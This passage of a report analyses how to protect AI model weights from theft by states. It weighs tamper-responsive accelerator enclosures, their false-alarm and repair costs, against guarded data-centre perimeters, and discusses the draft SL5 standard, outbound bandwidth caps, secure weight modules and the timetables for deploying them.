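| Destroys a rack of 72 | $2.9 million | $290 million |

Salpekar and colleagues say an ordinary training job on 100,000 GPUs can need ten minutes to recover from a failure. At one failure every 18 minutes, such a job already stops about 29,000 times a year, so another hundred stops would hardly be noticeable. Their method lets the rest of the cluster keep training while one part recovers, which cuts the lost time to three minutes. Erasing an accelerator's keys or destroying the accelerator during training would also stop the job, so the lost training time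 would add to the cost of the erasure or destruction itself.

The last row assumes that any one of the 72 enclosures can trigger the destruction of the whole rack. The owner would lose 7.2 per cent of the cluster every year. If each rack had a single enclosure with the same 0.1 per cent rate, about 1,400 racks would produce only one or two false alarms a year, and the average loss would fall to $4 million.

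A false alarm that erases keys is easily fixed only if the owner can restore them. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the alarm also wipes the private key that the chip uses to sign claims about itself. Without that key, the accelerator can't pass attestation, so a false alarm makes it useless for any job that requires proof of identity unless the manufacturer can issue a new key.

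More sensors make the enclosure harder to defeat but cause more false alarms. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, to avoid a single point of failure. Ten such sensors per enclosure, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, compared with 100 for one sensor. A sensible compromise would be to let any one sensor trigger erasure of the keys, but to require signals from two before the enclosure destroys anything.

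Alarms may also come in groups. If a pump fails and a row of racks overheats, every temperature sensor in the row could go off within minutes. An attacker who only wants to halt the owner's work could cause this deliberately, without breaching any enclosure. An AI company worried about sabotage as well as theft therefore has a strong reason to avoid automatic destruction.

The rate of 0.1 per cent is only an example, and nobody seems to have measured the false-alarm rate of an accelerator's enclosure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false alarm, such as 1,000 enclosures running for three years. The ten-day trial of radio sensing in a running server covered less than 0.03 enclosure-years. Heat makes false alarms harder to avoid because it shifts the readings of a capacitive cover,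 and an accelerator gets much hotter than the covers that Immler and colleagues tested.

### What owners might pay

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers might accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require the protection, and 20 per cent if there is high-level support for it. For a $40,000 accelerator, that would be $400 to $800, $2,000 or $8,000. No manufacturer seems to have published a price for an enclosure that fits an accelerator.

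Prices for certified security modules would be a poor guide to the cost of an accelerator enclosure. They cover a processor, software and certification as well as the mesh, and none of these modules has to get rid of a kilowatt of heat. Gekker and colleagues say that putting a full GPU into a tamper-resistant enclosure is substantially harder than building today's modules, which contain relatively simple chips.

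O'Gara and colleagues think it plausible that security features would add only a small percentage to the price, because leading AI chips are already so expensive. That may well be true of the parts, but the running costs could be larger. For a sealed tray that serves users, repairs would take about 0.4 per cent of capacity, encryption would take the 1 to 3 per cent that Asad and Grunseid measured, and false alarms that destroyed single accelerators would take another 0.1 per cent. The total of 1.5 to 3.5 per cent reaches or exceeds what Petrie and Aarne consider normal, and it excludes the price of the enclosure.

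A rack sealed for four years would lose about 10 per cent of its capacity to failed accelerators alone. Gekker and colleagues suggest a performance loss of less than 10 per cent as a target for a secure module, and a company would probably accept such a loss only for its most valuable models.

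## Guarding the building or guarding the chip

Every large data centre already has guards and locked doors, so an enclosure that reduces capacity by several per cent is worth buying only if it stops attacks that guards and locked doors would not. How many such attacks there are depends on who the attacker is and who owns the building.

### What Google does already

Google's data centres show how much protection a company can add without changing its chips. Google lists biometric checks, metal detection, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection at the data centres it builds for itself. These keep strangers out, but the company also plans for attackers who have permission to be on the data centre floor. *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center*, last updated in May 2024, covers the space between a person at arm's length from a machine and the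 software running on it.

Staff remove or disable exposed ports, and firmware locks the ones that remain. Machines report logins, newly attached devices and sensor alarms. Some racks have alarmed enclosures, which Google opens only to people with a valid reason and only for a limited time. If a rack's door alarm goes off and a machine inside signals that someone has opened its case, the system can stop sensitive programs, wipe their data, cut the rack off from the network and move the work elsewhere.

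The system is a tamper-responsive enclosure the size of a rack, made from door sensors and ordinary software. Google says that an attacker who reaches a machine therefore can't extract any data. That claim is too strong, because approved repairs also involve opening the rack and the case. The system presumably has to tolerate the same signals during a repair, which would give a dishonest technician a chance to extract data.

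### The case for the building

Vendors that exclude physical attacks from their threat models rely on the operator to prevent them. There is a good case for doing so, though few people argue in print that protecting the chip is pointless.

An attacker cannot bring a laser microscope or an ion beam machine into a guarded server hall, so an attack that needs one requires taking an accelerator out. The owner will notice that it is missing and can remove it from the key server's list of trusted chips before anyone has thinned the silicon. The identity key that the attacker extracts is then useless. A key from an accelerator bought on the open market is useless too, because that chip was never on the list.

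Attacks on a running machine need privacy. The TEE.fail researchers had to control the operating system and connect a logic analyser to the memory. A technician who is never alone and passes a metal detector on the way in would find that hard to arrange. Keeping technicians in pairs is also cheap. If a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 14 repairs a day, and two people spend two hours on each, that comes to

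14 × 2 × 2 = 56 hours of work a day

or seven eight-hour shifts, for accelerators worth about $4 billion.

A perimeter also protects things that no chip enclosure can. Thiergart points out that a stolen research idea may be only a few lines of code, which a rival could use without seeing the weights. Guards work with any accelerator, and their false alarms don't destroy hardware. Thiergart also argues that complexity gives attackers more targets, and a sensor network around every chip adds a lot of complexity. RAND's view that proven technology is enough to build SL5 facilities for running finished models also supports guarding the building.

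### The case for the chip

Guards keep out people without authorized access, but an OC5 operation can spend years corrupting someone who has it. Thiergart cites an engineer who stole more than 500 documents on chip design from Google. The theft involved no attack on hardware, but it happened at a company that most people in the field regard as a leader in security.

Working in pairs makes recruitment harder without preventing it. Suppose a state has recruited two of a site's 50 technicians, and the owner pairs staff at random for each shift. The chance that the two work together on a given day is 1 in 49, so in a year of 250 shifts they can expect to do so

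250 / 49 ≈ 5 times

The state needs two agents instead of one, and then has to wait about ten weeks. A criminal group might give up, but an intelligence service with years to work probably wouldn't. Repairs give the two agents a reason to open the machine.

The building may also belong to someone else. Even Google hosts some servers in third-party data centres. Gekker and colleagues expect confidential computing to let AI companies run closed models on customers' servers and on internet providers' equipment close to users. The guards at those sites answer to the customer or the provider, who may be the attacker.

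Seizure is the hardest attack for perimeter security to stop, because no private guard force can hold a building against the government of the country it stands in. Automatic wiping like Google's depends on sensors, a network and monitoring software, so an occupier might prevent it by cutting the network while keeping the power on. An enclosure with its own battery can erase its keys even when everything else is disconnected.

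The two arguments mostly concern different buildings. In a company's own hall in its home country, with a strict list of trusted chips, guards provide most of the protection and an enclosure mainly adds speed. On a customer's premises, or in a country that might seize the machines, the enclosure has to provide nearly all of the protection, and no public evidence shows that one could withstand a state with unlimited time.

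Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining the two approaches. The data centre would use attestation from its chips alongside tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, and let outsiders check all of them. An AI company could then assess a host's perimeter remotely before releasing a key. This would help against a careless host and perhaps a dishonest one, but cameras can't stop soldiers from forcing their way in. Aarne says much of the technology exists but nobody has written the precise standards it needs.

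### What the draft SL5 standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues want to guard both the building and the chip. Their March 2026 draft calls for every system with network access to protected models to be kept in rooms built to an applicable subset of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. The draft allows windows only where safety codes require them, and bans all wireless devices. Everyone enters through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops people from following someone else in.

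At least two people with the highest of five private clearance levels must be present at all times. Everyone else, including equipment vendors, needs a constant escort. The company would rescreen its most trusted people every 13 months, using a disclosure form modelled on the government's. Private vetting is inherently limited, according to the draft, and companies may need the government's help. Thiergart says the current government clearance process is also unsuitable, because it is too slow for AI companies and many of their technical staff aren't US citizens.

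The draft is much vaguer about the chips. Accelerators that hold the weights need tamper protection wherever data exist in plaintext, not just around the root of trust. Each organisation chooses its own mechanism after assessing its risks, and the mechanism may erase secrets after an alarm but doesn't have to. For the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, by contrast, the draft requires at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certification and two devices from different suppliers in series. Companies can already buy certified network encryptors but not tamper-responsive accelerators, and an appendix includes the question of whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

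| Subject | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | Construction to ICD 705 rules | Whether certification by the company's own security chief gives real assurance |
| People | Two fully cleared people present at all times | Whether private vetting is good enough |
| Accelerators | Tamper protection wherever data are plaintext | The mechanism, and whether suitable accelerators will exist in time |
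| Inspection | X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards | How often to repeat them |
| Outbound data | A limit enforced by hardware | The rate |

The buyer must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they reject unsigned code and block the host from accessing their memory. This would catch a feature that doesn't work, but the sample is unlikely to include the one machine that an intelligence service has altered.

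An enclosure would help most in the minutes before guards arrive. Under the rules for rooms, guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm if protected material is in the open and 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. Schneier described TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. An enclosure that erases its keys within milliseconds would provide protection until the guards arrived, and the guards would keep the intruder from having hours to work on it.

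### Limiting what can leave

Weights are large and most useful outputs are small, so an owner can limit how fast data leave the building. In the draft, the machines that handle the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the outbound rate. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, because compromised software can't raise it.

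Thiergart and colleagues don't give a rate. If the owner wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year, the limit is

8 × 10¹² bits / 31.5 million seconds ≈ 254 kilobits per second

At four bytes per token, about 7,900 tokens can leave each second, which would be plenty for a research group. But a million people each receiving 50 tokens a second need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate the whole model could leave in 83 minutes. The draft states its assumption that models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where that assumption fails. It seems to fail for a public chatbot.

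A limit that makes the theft take a year may also be too loose, because an operation can last several years. To make the theft take five years, the limit would have to drop to about 51 kilobits, or 1,600 tokens, per second. A thief who stores each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the time. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only an experiment's plan for less capable models to carry out.

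The bandwidth limit doesn't protect a key, since 256 bits get through in about a millisecond. A thief with the key still needs the encrypted file. Under the draft, each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and any transfer too big for the limit travels on encrypted physical media. Moving a new model to a second site over the capped connection would take a year, so somebody will carry it there on disks, and a thief who already has the key would only need to steal those. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge a different drawback, that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible. They raise the possibility of exchanging training updates once a day on disks.

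### The secure weight module

A secure weight module would apply the same principle inside the machine. It is a proposed device that stores a model's weights, does all the computing with them behind a tamper-resistant boundary, and lets outsiders do little more than send in a question and receive an answer. Gekker and colleagues describe four parts:

- An accelerator that can only run finished models. It has a small set of instructions and no operating system or drivers. Its memory has a store for the weights and a separate area for everything else, with fixed connections that never carry weights into the second area. An independent monitor checks that the chip performs only valid operations.
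- An enclosure designed to stop OC5 attackers, which goes beyond FIPS 140-3 and includes intrusion detection, zeroization and protection against side channels.
- An interface that limits how much each answer reveals about the model.
- Procedures for attestation, keys and updates, which have to settle who holds the keys. In today's TEEs, that role falls to the hardware vendor by default.

Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple chip is correct, which is probably impractical for a commodity processor with billions of transistors. Gekker and colleagues aim to keep the performance loss under 10 per cent, and they expect the accelerator's design to be a bigger obstacle to this than the security features. Size will be another difficulty. A one-terabyte model needs about ten of today's packages, so the module would have to enclose all of them or encrypt the links between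 them.

The module ranked high for importance, but Gekker and colleagues gave it a cost-effectiveness score of only 0.03, compared with 2.29 for a public library of security guidance. The score is importance divided by effort, so quick jobs tend to score higher than anything that takes years of chip design.

Even a perfect module would leak some of the model's value through its answers. In distillation, an attacker trains another model to imitate the first one's outputs. A connection so slow that stealing a one-terabyte model would take a year still carries 250 billion tokens of output in that time, plenty to train an imitation if the attacker can collect it. To make this harder, the interface can return only the most likely words instead of the full list of probabilities, hide the model's reasoning, add noise and flag suspicious questions. Each of these defenses also makes the model less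 useful or more annoying for honest users, and Gekker and colleagues call the problem unsolved for many uses.

The module also protects a model only after training. It permits only inference, so it can't replace the training cluster, where the weights spend months beforehand. The SL5 Task Force is mainly worried about a company using AI to automate AI research. Such a company would be training models almost continuously, so a thief would target the training cluster instead.

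### Proving how chips are used

Petrie and Aarne want similar enclosures for another reason. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would let an AI developer prove to a regulator or a rival country that its accelerators had followed agreed rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train one model. Guards don't help here because they work for the accelerators' owner, who is the one suspected of cheating.

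The design has two main components. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's activity, checks it against the rules and signs a certificate, so inspectors don't have to see the model. A secure enclosure stops the owner from disconnecting the processor or feeding it false data. In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can also block forbidden jobs. An existing prototype is much simpler and measures power consumption.

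Whoever can change the rules gains power over the accelerators, so the processor would accept only updates approved by parties named in advance. Petrie and Aarne want the processor's design to be open to inspection. They also suggest fitting several processors from different manufacturers and comparing their results, so that a backdoor in one would show up.

The two purposes can conflict. One option gives the guarantee processor direct access to an accelerator's HBM, so one more component can read plaintext weights. Petrie and Aarne note that, as of April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked other companies' devices from such access. An owner worried about theft would want to keep that block in place.

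### Four timetables

Published estimates measure different things, so they are easy to misread. This table assumes that work starts in January 2027:

| Step | Estimated time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Develop tamper protection against states | 18 months to 4 years | Mid-2028 to the start of 2031 |
| Add security hardware to all leading accelerator designs | 1 to 4 years | 2028 to the start of 2031 |
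| The same, plus the time until older accelerators no longer matter | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| SL5 Task Force's goal | | 2028 or 2029 |

Gekker and colleagues give the first estimate and attribute it to leading firms. Their source is a chapter in a 2023 handbook on encryption technology, which is weak support for a schedule involving accelerators that use over a kilowatt. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete weight module to take several years.

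The third estimate is by Petrie and Aarne. They add the 1 to 4 years for new designs to figures from the research group Epoch AI, which imply that an accelerator generation stops being useful for leading models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Rules about AI training depend on that wait, since someone could evade them by using old accelerators without the new hardware. The wait matters much less for preventing theft, because an owner who wants to protect one model needs only enough new accelerators to run it and can use the older ones for less valuable work.

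Even so, the Task Force's goal of the end of 2029 is tight. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change to an NVIDIA accelerator takes about three years from design to release. On that schedule, a change begun in January 2027 would miss the goal. Retrofitted enclosures could arrive sooner, but their designers would have to solve the heat and repair problems without the chip maker's help.

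Shielding and continuous walls are far easier to include during construction than to add around a working cluster. IAPS warns that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The Task Force therefore concentrates on decisions companies must make years ahead, and hopes that a company that has made them could switch to SL5 within six months. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

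### Who has paid for what

No laboratory, cloud company or government seems to have announced a tamper-responsive enclosure around a data-centre accelerator. Companies have invested in perimeters and confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential inference to Microsoft's cloud, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same for Amazon's. Google says it relies on the physical security of its data centres, and it also contributes to open-source designs for roots of trust.

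AI laboratories have given time to SL5, but there is little sign that they have given much money. The draft standard thanks OpenAI's heads of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but notes that this doesn't mean they endorse it. The Institute for Security and Technology plans to prototype security measures for whole clusters and to propose joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the US defence research agency.

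Among chip makers, AMD has come closest, but its sensor die is for a different class of chip. Key-management products are further along than the hardware they depend on. OPAQUE's scheme for locking weights to approved machines has a public demonstration, but Pogorelec reports that the demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestation from real chips.

Petrie and Aarne's study, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also mentions rumours of US government projects with more advanced defences than anything on sale, though outsiders can't verify these rumours. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposes that the US government run a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, argued in a 2025 submission to the government that companies won't do this alone because a developer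 that pays for protection against state hackers risks falling behind rivals that don't. It calls this a market failure.

The federal government doesn't appear to have taken up that role. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) was still urging it to treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national responsibility instead of a business decision. Some states have acted on their own. Illinois was among the first, with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the law requires large developers to adopt cybersecurity safeguards that protect their weights from theft and tampering. A developer could probably comply without changing its chips.
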